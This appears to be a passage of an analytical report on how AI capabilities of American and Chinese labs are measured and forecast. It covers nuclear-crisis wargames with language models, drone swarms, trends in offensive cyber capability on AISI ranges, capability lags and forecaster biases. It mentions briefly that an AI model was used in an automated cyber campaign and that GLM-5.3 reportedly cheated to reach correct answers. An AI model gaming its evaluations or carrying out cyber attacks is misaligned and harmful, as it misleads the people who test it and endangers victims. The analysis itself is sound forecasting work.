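The results also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, Claude Sonnet 4 won every time and GPT-5.2 never won. In games with one, Claude won a third of the time and GPT-5.2 won three quarters of the time. An analyst who had seen only games without a deadline would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for games with one.

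War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes other wargamers' attempt to reproduce the same escalation. Their models kept reaching peaceful outcomes, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the wargamers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. The wargamers suggest that the game's objective, rather than the model's character, causes escalation. They ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't rule out other explanations, including their use of free-form moves where Payne had offered a menu.

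Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler design that allowed many more repetitions. They gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On crisis questions, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM, and most of GLM's 23% were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers.

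Counting games instead of answers explains a good part of the difference between that result and the nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games. His games lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing each time, so each game had roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The scenarios, the models and the pressure that builds up over a game have to explain the rest.

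The two Chinese developers are at opposite ends of Jensen and colleagues' range, so the results don't support any claim about a "Chinese" model's attitude to nuclear weapons. Individual models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a documented case that it is safe, and that ordinary benchmarks can't supply one. For someone estimating a rival's strength, these experiments mainly show what might go wrong if the rival's officers took a model's advice, and provide hardly any evidence that the advice would win a war.

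### Drones and swarms

The gap between a model's test score and its military effect is widest for physical weapons. Remler thinks current AI systems cope badly with jamming, damaged sensors and an enemy who is trying to fool them. Large models also need more power than a small weapon can supply. A drone could send its pictures to a data centre instead, but the enemy could jam the link, and a drone flying at 100 km/h travels about 55 metres during a two-second wait for an answer.

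A developer can shrink the model to fit on board. Remler expects this to help, because a small model can keep most of a large one's skill at a narrow task. Beihang University, a research partner of the Chinese army, has filed patents for using DeepSeek's models to improve the decisions of drone swarms. But the published benchmark score was measured on the large model, not the shrunken one.

Even perfect software would improve only part of the result. Roughly:

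hits = drones launched × share that arrive × share that find a target × share that hit it

Suppose an army launches 200 drones, half arrive, half of those find a target and 40% of those hit it. That makes 20 hits. If better software raises the hit rate to 80%, the army gets 40 hits. Doubling the number of drones built and launched would have the same effect. If the enemy then improves its jamming so that only 10% of the 200 drones arrive, the army gets eight hits even with the better software, fewer than it had before. An analyst therefore has to know about radios, cameras and factories to estimate the military effect of a software improvement. Some software also helps drones arrive, for instance by letting them navigate without a radio link, so the factors aren't completely separate.

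Chinese state television has claimed that one soldier can supervise about 200 drones. This is believable as a demonstration, since light-show companies fly thousands of drones from one computer when each drone follows a rehearsed path and nobody interferes with it. The number of drones is therefore less informative than how much the soldier has to decide. If each drone needs a human decision every ten minutes, 200 drones require one every three seconds, and nobody can keep evaluating targets at that rate for hours. At that scale, the drones must be making most of the choices themselves or following a fixed plan.

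A useful test would show how many of the 200 drones kept working under jamming, how many found targets nobody had pointed out to them, and how often they picked the wrong one. It would also record how many people worked off camera, since the single soldier may be part of a large team. Somebody has to charge, arm, launch and repair the drones, and a unit has to train with them often enough to learn how they fail. If preparing one drone takes a technician six minutes, preparing 200 takes 20 hours.

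The army's published requests from 2023 and 2024 included one for controlling more than 80 aircraft over long distances, so it has wanted a system like this since at least 2024. A television report is modest evidence that a prototype exists. Because broadcasters have reason to show only successful flights, the report is very weak evidence about whether ordinary units have the system, and no evidence about whether it would work against Taiwanese or American jammers.

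### Does a lead of a few months matter?

Some analysts think the contest over the best model is mostly irrelevant, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. The Cipher Brief argues that the military that adopts AI fastest will win the AI race, whoever has the best model. It warns that this could be China, because China can order its technology companies to work for its army "tomorrow", while the United States first has to pass a bill. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy stating that moving too slowly is riskier than moving imperfectly, but the budget didn't reflect this, according to The Cipher Brief.

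"Tomorrow" is an exaggeration. Remler agrees that no Chinese company can refuse the party's requests, but he finds that practical obstacles slow adoption. A law that forces a company to hand over its model gives the army access, but the army must still connect the model to old software, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and persuade officers to trust it. Chinese defence experts have complained about such obstacles in their own writing, which CSET examined in an earlier study. Experts who want a bigger budget may exaggerate these problems, but they are unlikely to invent them to please American readers.

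The dispute becomes clearer with a little arithmetic. If adoption time means the months between a model's release and its regular use by a military unit, then:

gap in use = model lag + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time

The lags in the table are roughly those that testers found in 2026. The adoption times are made up.

| Task | Model lag | American adoption | Chinese adoption | China's gap in use |
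|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 months | 36 months | 24 months | 5 months ahead |
| Planning | 7 months | 36 months | 48 months | 19 months behind |
| Cyber attack | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months behind |
| Cyber attack | 4 months | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months behind |

A one-year error in either adoption time matters more for planning than the entire model lag. An analyst would learn more from watching one Chinese military exercise than from another round of benchmarks. But adoption takes so little time for cyber attacks that the model lag accounts for a large part of the lag in military effect.

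Remler expects AI to affect American security most immediately through Chinese cyber campaigns and considers other military uses immature. A cyber attacker needs no new weapon, the target is already online, and a team that writes attack software can start using a new model the day it comes out. Anthropic has reported that a group, probably Chinese, used one of its models to run an almost fully automated cyber campaign. Anthropic could cut off that group's access, but no American company can do that to a group running a Chinese model on its own computers.

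The claim that cyber capability needs little absorption applies much better to stealing data from whichever companies are vulnerable than to shutting down a chosen port at the start of an invasion. The theft takes a model, some computers and a few skilled people, while the shutdown takes months of undetected access, knowledge of which machines matter and a commander willing to rely on the result.

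Armies don't always need years to put AI to use in other work either. Remler cites reports that Claude helped the US military select targets in Iran in 2026, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the reports are right, an armed force can use a recent commercial model in a real war for office work that consists of sorting information. But the number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and no public data show how many targets the same staff would have prepared without Claude, or how many of the targets were mistakes. The case is decent evidence that the military used Claude, but much weaker evidence that Claude changed the outcome.

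The value of a four-month lead in cyber also depends on the defenders. If American companies use the better model to find and fix their security flaws before a Chinese model can exploit them, the lead could prevent a lot of damage. But a hospital that takes a year to install a security update gets no benefit from it.

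## Projecting forward and stating a probability

A hospital that takes a year to install a security update needs to know what attackers' models will be able to do a year from now, but tests only measure models that already exist. Analysts have four main ways to look ahead. They can extend a trend in scores, add a capability lag to the date when the leader reached a given level, forecast inputs such as chips, or pool the judgments of experts.

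### Extending a trend

Trend forecasts of AI capability mostly use the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Testers measure the length by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI takes the best model at each date and fits an exponential curve through the results. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

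2^(12/*d*)

AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Growth over one year would be 2.8-fold under the first estimate and 5.9-fold under the second. Over two years, it would be 8-fold under the first and 34-fold under the second.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on similar tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. Its results, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, depend heavily on where the trend line starts.

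| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

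AISI recalculated the February doubling time leaving out each model in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. But this check can't detect an error that affects every model, such as a badly chosen set of tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

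The token budget matters even more than the choice of models. According to The Decoder, a larger budget raised one model's horizon in the Lyptus study from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress.

The method can fail badly when tested on an event that has already happened. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours, which is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon, or 6.2 doublings. From that model's release in September 2025, the 4.7-month doubling trend points to early 2028 and the 8-month trend to late 2029. Mythos Preview first took over the network in April 2026, nearly two years before the earlier forecast, and a newer version did so in six of ten attempts in May.

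The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the trend, because AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on the range and a success rate of six in ten is an easier standard than 80%. But an analyst in 2025 forecasting when a model would take over a small network would have had to guess the effect of both differences.

By spring 2026 the best models were also too capable for the tests to measure well. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so the upper end of its estimated horizon means very little. Without the token limit, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the latest models. METR has the same problem with its software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also warns that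 it may measure a new model late or skip it.

The latest measurement of the leading models therefore comes from a harder range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took over a well-protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI hadn't planted a route through this network, though Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

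This is strong evidence of rapid progress, but it can't replace the old trend line, because a score that goes from zero to 100% in one generation of models doesn't show how far the new models exceed what the test requires.

Trends can also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that METR's horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. The reasoning seems sound, because a company that uses a twentieth of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold, but one that already uses half can at most double it. American companies had reportedly passed half by autumn 2026, so the slowdown should be starting. The Zero Energy results show no sign of it, but results from a single range are weak evidence about the overall trend.

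### Adding a lag to the leader's date

If Chinese models usually reach a level six months after American ones, an analyst can add six months to the date of an American achievement instead of predicting scores. But the forecast requires the catch-up time, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. This can differ from the capability lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level.

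Let *G* be the gap in points on a scale like CAISI's. Then

capability lag = *G* / leader's monthly gain

catch-up time = *G* / follower's monthly gain

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5. If the leader has been gaining 54 points a month, the lag is 8.5 months. But if DeepSeek gains 40 points a month, an assumed figure, it will need 11.5 months to reach GPT-5.5's level. An analyst who used the lag as the forecast would give a date three months too early.

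The follower still won't have caught the leader after those 11.5 months. At 54 points a month, the leader will have gained another 621 points, and the lag will have grown from 8.5 months to 11.5. Adding today's lag to the leader's date works only if both sides progress at the same rate, so the lag stays the same.

In cyber, the error may be in the opposite direction. AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The midpoint fell by about 2.5 months in roughly a year, which implies that the followers were improving about a fifth faster than the leaders. At that pace, a follower would close a 460-point gap in about seven months. Both estimates are based on very few models, so they are weak evidence that the lag will keep shrinking.

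Dividing a capability gap by the rate of progress is also unreliable because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on its general capability index. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, is similar in points. Dividing by OpenAI's pace would therefore give a lag of about eight months, twice what Epoch found by looking up dates. When a leader has just jumped ahead, the gap in points is large but the lag is still short.

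The same method gives January to May 2027 for the first open-weight model to solve Zero Energy, four to eight months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Oddly, that is only four months after the range for "The Last Ones", because the leaders reached the two results four months apart. If the leaders' latest advance depended on something followers can't copy quickly, the forecast will be too early.

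### Forecasting chips and asking experts

Forecasts of inputs work best over several years. A chip factory takes years to build, so an analyst can make a useful estimate today of how many chips China will have in 2028 and how many copies of a model it could run. The same forecast is much less useful for predicting when a particular capability will arrive.

Huawei's expected output for 2026, for instance, would increase China's stock of AI chips by almost half. If all of those chips went into a proportionally larger training run, the Institute for Progress's rate of progress implies a gain of less than two months' progress. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese evaluation that 日本時事新聞 reported, and Z.ai had released that predecessor only about two months earlier. A forecast based on chip deliveries would have missed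 this jump. The method also fails when the count is wrong, as with Soviet uranium, or when the rival gets the capability another way, such as through distillation.

Pooled expert judgments can reflect evidence that doesn't fit any formula, such as a rumour that a release is near. Suppose five experts give the chance of an event as 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The average is 27% and the median is 20%. Converting each answer to odds, multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability gives 21%. The average is higher than the other two results because the two highest estimates pull it up.

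Whichever formula the analyst picks, pooling estimates helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Most people who follow Chinese AI read the same few reports from CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI, so 50 of them may know little more than five. The Anthropic and OpenAI officials who estimated the general lag both worked for companies that compete with Chinese developers. Experts can also share a wrong assumption, like the forecasters who greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the biology trial. It helps if each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's, because the analyst can then see how many separate pieces of evidence the group has.

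### When will a Chinese open-weight model pass "The Last Ones"?

A real forecast has to combine these methods. Take the following question, as it stood in early December 2026:

> When will an open-weight model from a Chinese company complete "The Last Ones" in at least six of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt?

The leader, a newer version of Mythos Preview, did this in May 2026. Testers in 2026 mostly measured lags of four to eight months, so a first guess is September 2026 to January 2027. GLM-5.2 lagged by about seven months on this range, which points to December. However, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* indicates that AISI considers its range figure weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks.

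The starting date is slightly uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 60% will succeed at least six times out of ten in only 63% of such tests, and one with a rate of 40% will do so in 17%, so Mythos Preview may have been lucky in May. By July the best American models had scored six and seven, so the leaders had clearly reached about that level by then. Starting from July would move the first guess to between November and March.

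Most of the September-to-January window has now passed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts in July. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, is stronger, but The Straits Times reports only CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag and no score on this range, so the forecaster has to infer the score.

Four months before August, the best models were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which each completed the range three times in ten. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further back on Epoch AI's cyber index. Six or seven months before August, the best American model that AISI has reported on was Opus 4.6, which never completed the range. Even if CAISI is right and GLM-5.3 succeeds 30% of the time, it has only about a 5% chance of completing the range at least six times in ten attempts.

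Other tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that CAISI is closer to the truth, at least for writing exploits. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. These are Anthropic's results, and Fasano and colleagues, who work there, use them to argue that Mythos-like capability has begun to spread. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but it would have little reason to exaggerate how close a cheaper rival's model comes to its own.

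Taking over a network requires more than writing exploits. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Irregular's view that GLM-5.3 follows a progression already seen in closed models since GPT-5.2. If so, the next version or two should succeed more reliably.

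DeepSeek may be closer still. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, the firm Vals tested models on simulated company networks, and a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks while OpenAI's restricted Daybreak completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek. But the models were following multi-step instructions, and it is much easier to score well on the share of tasks completed than on complete takeovers.

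K3's single success allows a rough check. Going from one success in ten to six in ten raises the odds from 0.11 to 1.5. That is a factor of 13.5, or about 450 points on CAISI's scale. Gaining 450 points takes a little over eight months from K3's release at 54 points a month, and about eleven at 40, so the projected date for reaching six in ten falls between late March and late June 2027.

That estimate treats the whole attack as one task. If the attack is a chain of 32 equally difficult steps, the success rate per step has to rise only from 93.1% to 98.4%. This raises the odds on each step by a factor of 4.6, or about 270 points. The model would need five to seven months to improve that much, so it would reach this level between mid-December and early February.

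Both calculations use the rate at which general capability improves, but cyber skills may improve faster. American models went from no completions with Opus 4.6 to six with Mythos Preview about three months later. UK AISI doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

### Allowing for the new restrictions

By 31 March 2027, ten and a half months will have passed since the leader's result. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months on general tests since 2023, seven on average, so past lags alone suggest about an 80% chance that a capable Chinese model will be public by then. K3's single success and GLM-5.3's probable failure lower this to perhaps 70%.

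The American restrictions on chip rental and distillation reduce the probability further, but not by much at first. The rental rule gives existing data centres until about mid-February to get a licence, and by then developers will have done most of the training for any model released by the end of March. The defences against distillation started earlier and may matter more in cyber. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why K3 does so much worse at exploits than the leaders. A model that learned its skills from the outputs of American models may lack skills that those outputs don't cover, and better defences would make that problem worse.

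It seems reasonable to assume that the restrictions will have caused a two-week delay by March. The chance that a capable model is public rises by about ten points a month around then, so the delay lowers the March estimate by five points, from 70% to 65%. The restrictions should have more effect from April, so the estimate rises only to 75% by the end of June.

Whether anyone reports the result is a separate question. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published their K3 results a week after the model's release, and CAISI took about a month for GLM-5.3. But AISI has moved on to harder ranges and may stop publishing scores on this one. A Chinese developer might also hold back the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing.

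| By | An able Chinese model is public | An institute has reported a pass, if one is public | An institute has reported a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| 31 March 2027 | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| 30 June 2027 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| 31 December 2027 | 90% | 85% | 77% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Its figures are less exact than they look, because they are calculated from judgments. Another careful forecaster with the same evidence could easily say 50% or 75% where the table has 65%.

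### Using the official probability words

American intelligence agencies have an official vocabulary for such judgments. After the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring the agencies to explain their uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. Its current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), links seven expressions to ranges of probability.

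| Expression | Probability | Where the forecast falls |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | – |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Reported pass by December 2026 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Able model by December 2026; reported pass by March 2027 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | – |
| Likely | 55–80% | Able model by March or June 2027; reported pass by June or December 2027 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Able model by December 2027 |
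| Almost certain | 95–99% | – |

Under *ICD 203*, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. They aren't supposed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A finished judgment might read:

> A Chinese open-weight model that can complete "The Last Ones" in at least six of ten attempts will likely be public by 31 March 2027 (65%). The British or American institute is unlikely to have reported such a result by then (39%), but will likely have done so by 30 June 2027 (60%). We have moderate confidence in the judgment about capability and low confidence in the judgments about reporting.

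Confidence in the capability judgment is moderate because several organisations have run the Chinese models themselves and their estimates of the lag differ by only a few months. It isn't high, because the forecast relies on an inferred score for GLM-5.3 and on the release plans of a few companies. The reporting judgments depend on what two government institutes decide to publish, and there is very little evidence about that.

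Some practitioners dislike the scale. A former intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used it. He finds it restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks plain words such as "likely" work better. Plain words make sense on a phone call, where speed matters, but in a written forecast "likely" could mean 56% or 79%, and a reader deciding whether to pay for new defences may care about the difference. Adding the number takes only a few characters, and the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its product lines as early as 1976.

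The directive also asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, what would change their uncertainty. The table shows how some observations would change the 65% chance that an able model will be public by 31 March. Each row assumes nothing else has changed.

| Observation | New estimate |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 completes the range in four or five of ten attempts | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 completes it once or not at all | 50% |
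| A new Chinese open-weight model averages 25 or more of the 32 steps by the end of January | 80% |
| No leading Chinese developer releases a new flagship by the end of February | 35% |
| Beijing stops developers from publishing weights of models with strong cyber skills | 25% |
| The first model trained mostly after the new distillation defences does no better at exploits than its predecessor | 50% |
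| AISI stops publishing results for "The Last Ones" | 65%, but a reported pass by then falls to about 15% |

The institutes could settle the first two rows without waiting for a new model. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, and ten attempts would use at most a billion tokens.

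## Biases in these forecasts and how to check them

A forecast of when a Chinese model will take over a simulated network depends on a dozen judgments, most of them based on little data. Random mistakes in those judgments partly cancel out, but biases push the forecast in the same direction each time.

### Ambitions, resources and examples

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in 2026 that Americans overrate China because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole. Ambitions are easy to find because the Chinese government publishes its plans. Chinese and American developers start from largely the same, mostly Western, internet, for example, but outsiders conclude that Chinese developers have better data because their government treats data as a strategic national asset. Qian's evidence is that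 only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers.

Counting a rival's resources can make it look too strong or too weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, a commonly cited advantage, but industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and spare power can't replace missing chips. An analyst who considered only China's chip shortage could have expected its models to trail by nearly two years, but testers found a gap of six to eight months.

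A single example, often a person, can mislead a forecaster. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, so at most 13 had returned to China. A forecaster who looked only at Yang Zhilin, who came back from the United States and now runs Moonshot, could wrongly conclude that Chinese researchers are generally going home.

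An analyst can check for all three mistakes by writing down every step between the evidence and the conclusion, then looking for evidence of each step. For example, electricity leads to a better model only if a developer has chips and a data centre and uses both for training. To infer a trend from one returning researcher, the analyst needs a count of everyone who could have returned.

Qian wants to stop fear of China from becoming a permanent argument against slowing AI development. She therefore collects exaggerations of Chinese strength but not underestimates, and she doesn't measure how common either is.

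### The DeepSeek shock

People tend to overestimate the chance of things that come easily to mind, and few events in AI come to mind as easily as DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* treats the release as the event that revealed the gap between American and Chinese AI to be far narrower than people had assumed. Qian thinks many Americans are still shocked by it.

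The figure of about $6 million for training DeepSeek's model comes from the company's technical report on V3, the model it used to build R1. DeepSeek counted about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, or $5.6 million, and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure isn't comparable with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, because it covers the rent for one training run, while their spending paid for buildings and chips that last for years.

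R1 was still a real achievement, and people who had thought China was years behind were right to change their minds. But the gap did not keep closing at that speed. Fifteen months later, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. After any surprise, it helps to check how far the lag has moved from its average since 2023, which is seven months, and whether the next few releases move it further.

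### Old evidence and cautious experts

Old evidence makes an improving rival look weaker than it is. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because researchers publish papers a year or more after the work, but some comes from using an outdated starting point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given $4.7 billion as the starting point, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. A December figure would have been about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains a small part of the error.

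Caution among experts explains more. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have since resolved. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

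The table sets that tournament beside later surveys. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did |
| Best Cybench (hacking) score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
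| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| AI matches the best of five virology teams on a written test | Mostly after 2030 | April 2025 |
| Novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5% |

Epoch AI's respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They were close on mathematics and too optimistic about SWE-bench. From the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI guesses that they hadn't extended the existing trend and had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Anyone who reasoned the second way confused what a model can do with what its developer will admit. This distinction also matters when the developer is Chinese.

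In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected that the best LiveCodeBench Pro score would not reach 33% until the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed.

Forecasters don't underestimate every technology. In the 2022 tournament, they were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A plausible explanation for why they underestimated AI is that good forecasters learn to expect little change. That habit works well for questions about wars and pandemics but badly for a technology whose test scores double or triple in a year.

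Experts may still be forecasting below the trend. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. At AISI's 4.2-month doubling time for this measure, growth in the six months after publication alone would bring it to four hours. The experts may turn out to be right, since trends do slow.

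### The same subject, with errors in both directions

The last two rows of the table concern virology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, about twice the virologists' average.

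The laboratory trial described earlier then surprised forecasters in the opposite direction, because novices with AI did worse than predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) breaks down the forecasts that 77 people made before seeing the results. The median superforecaster predicted that 16% of novices with AI would complete the three tasks and the median virologist predicted 40%, but only 5.2% did. Although the trial was small and the true rate could be as high as about 13%, the overall median forecast was twice that.

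The survey included only 17 virologists, so their poor performance may be partly due to chance. Still, the two results make it hard to defend a general rule such as "experts underestimate AI". Experts underestimated how quickly scores on written tests would rise, but overestimated how much models with those scores would help novices. An analyst who raised every forecast to correct the first error would have made the second worse. Forecasts of model scores therefore need a separate correction from forecasts of what people achieve with the models.

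### Did Chinese progress surprise the agencies?

Axios's *Behind the Curtain* reported in June 2026 that China and Japan had gained on the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. This may be an official admission of an underestimate, but the wording is Axios's and its official sources are unnamed. Those officials were also explaining why the Five Eyes agencies had just issued an urgent warning.

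The part of the claim about Japan warrants caution. Axios's example is a product from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between other developers' publicly available models, and the evidence for its performance comes from the company itself. Japan may have found a good way to use existing models without getting closer to building one of its own.

The agencies have also not published any earlier forecast that gave a date and a level of capability, so outsiders can't tell whether they were wrong by a month or by two years, or whether officials remember their earlier views correctly. The obvious check is to record the forecast before the event.

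### Assuming that the rival has the same goal

American analysts once overestimated the Soviet heavy bomber force because they assumed Soviet leaders wanted the air force that American leaders would have wanted. Analysts could make the same mistake about China and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can. American Affairs describes a common American belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage. An analyst who assumes Chinese leaders share that belief will expect them to put all their resources into one enormous training run.

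The evidence suggests that Beijing mostly wants AI for economic and industrial uses. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that the Chinese policy debate is less abstract and concentrates on these uses. Beijing wants AI to be, by 2030, a $100 billion industry that creates more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. He thinks they care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products. Unitree, a Chinese company, reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

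Assuming that China is also racing to build AGI can bias an estimate of its capabilities in either direction. An analyst may overestimate China by imagining a secret project for which there is no evidence. The same analyst may underestimate China by concluding from a small training budget that it is losing, and overlooking the factories and armed forces that are adopting cheaper models.

But Chinese companies would have to emphasise efficiency whatever their goals, because they can't get enough chips or money to compete on size. This weakens the argument that their goals are different, as Chan partly concedes. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If the shortage ended, Chinese companies' priorities might change. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about AGI, and RAND and Chan note that China also wants AI for its armed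 forces.

To test the assumption, an analyst can list what the rival would do under each goal if it suddenly had more chips. A government that wanted AGI would presumably give most of them to one or two leading developers, while one that wanted adoption would spread them among cloud services, factories and local governments. China's chip supply is growing, so outsiders may soon have better evidence about which goal its government is pursuing.

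### Who gains from each answer

JPMorganChase points out that the governments and companies of both countries have little reason to reveal their progress or limits. Most of the organisations involved could benefit from either a claim or its opposite, so asking who benefits, as readers often do, is of limited help in judging the claim. The table's entries are inferences from what each organisation sells or is responsible for, not findings about what any of them has done.

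| Who | Possible gain if China looks close | Possible gain if China looks far behind |
|---|---|---|
| American AI laboratories | Tighter chip rules and action against distillation, which hold back competitors | Customers and investors who will pay for the best model |
| American chip sellers | An argument that export controls have failed | An argument that exports are safe |
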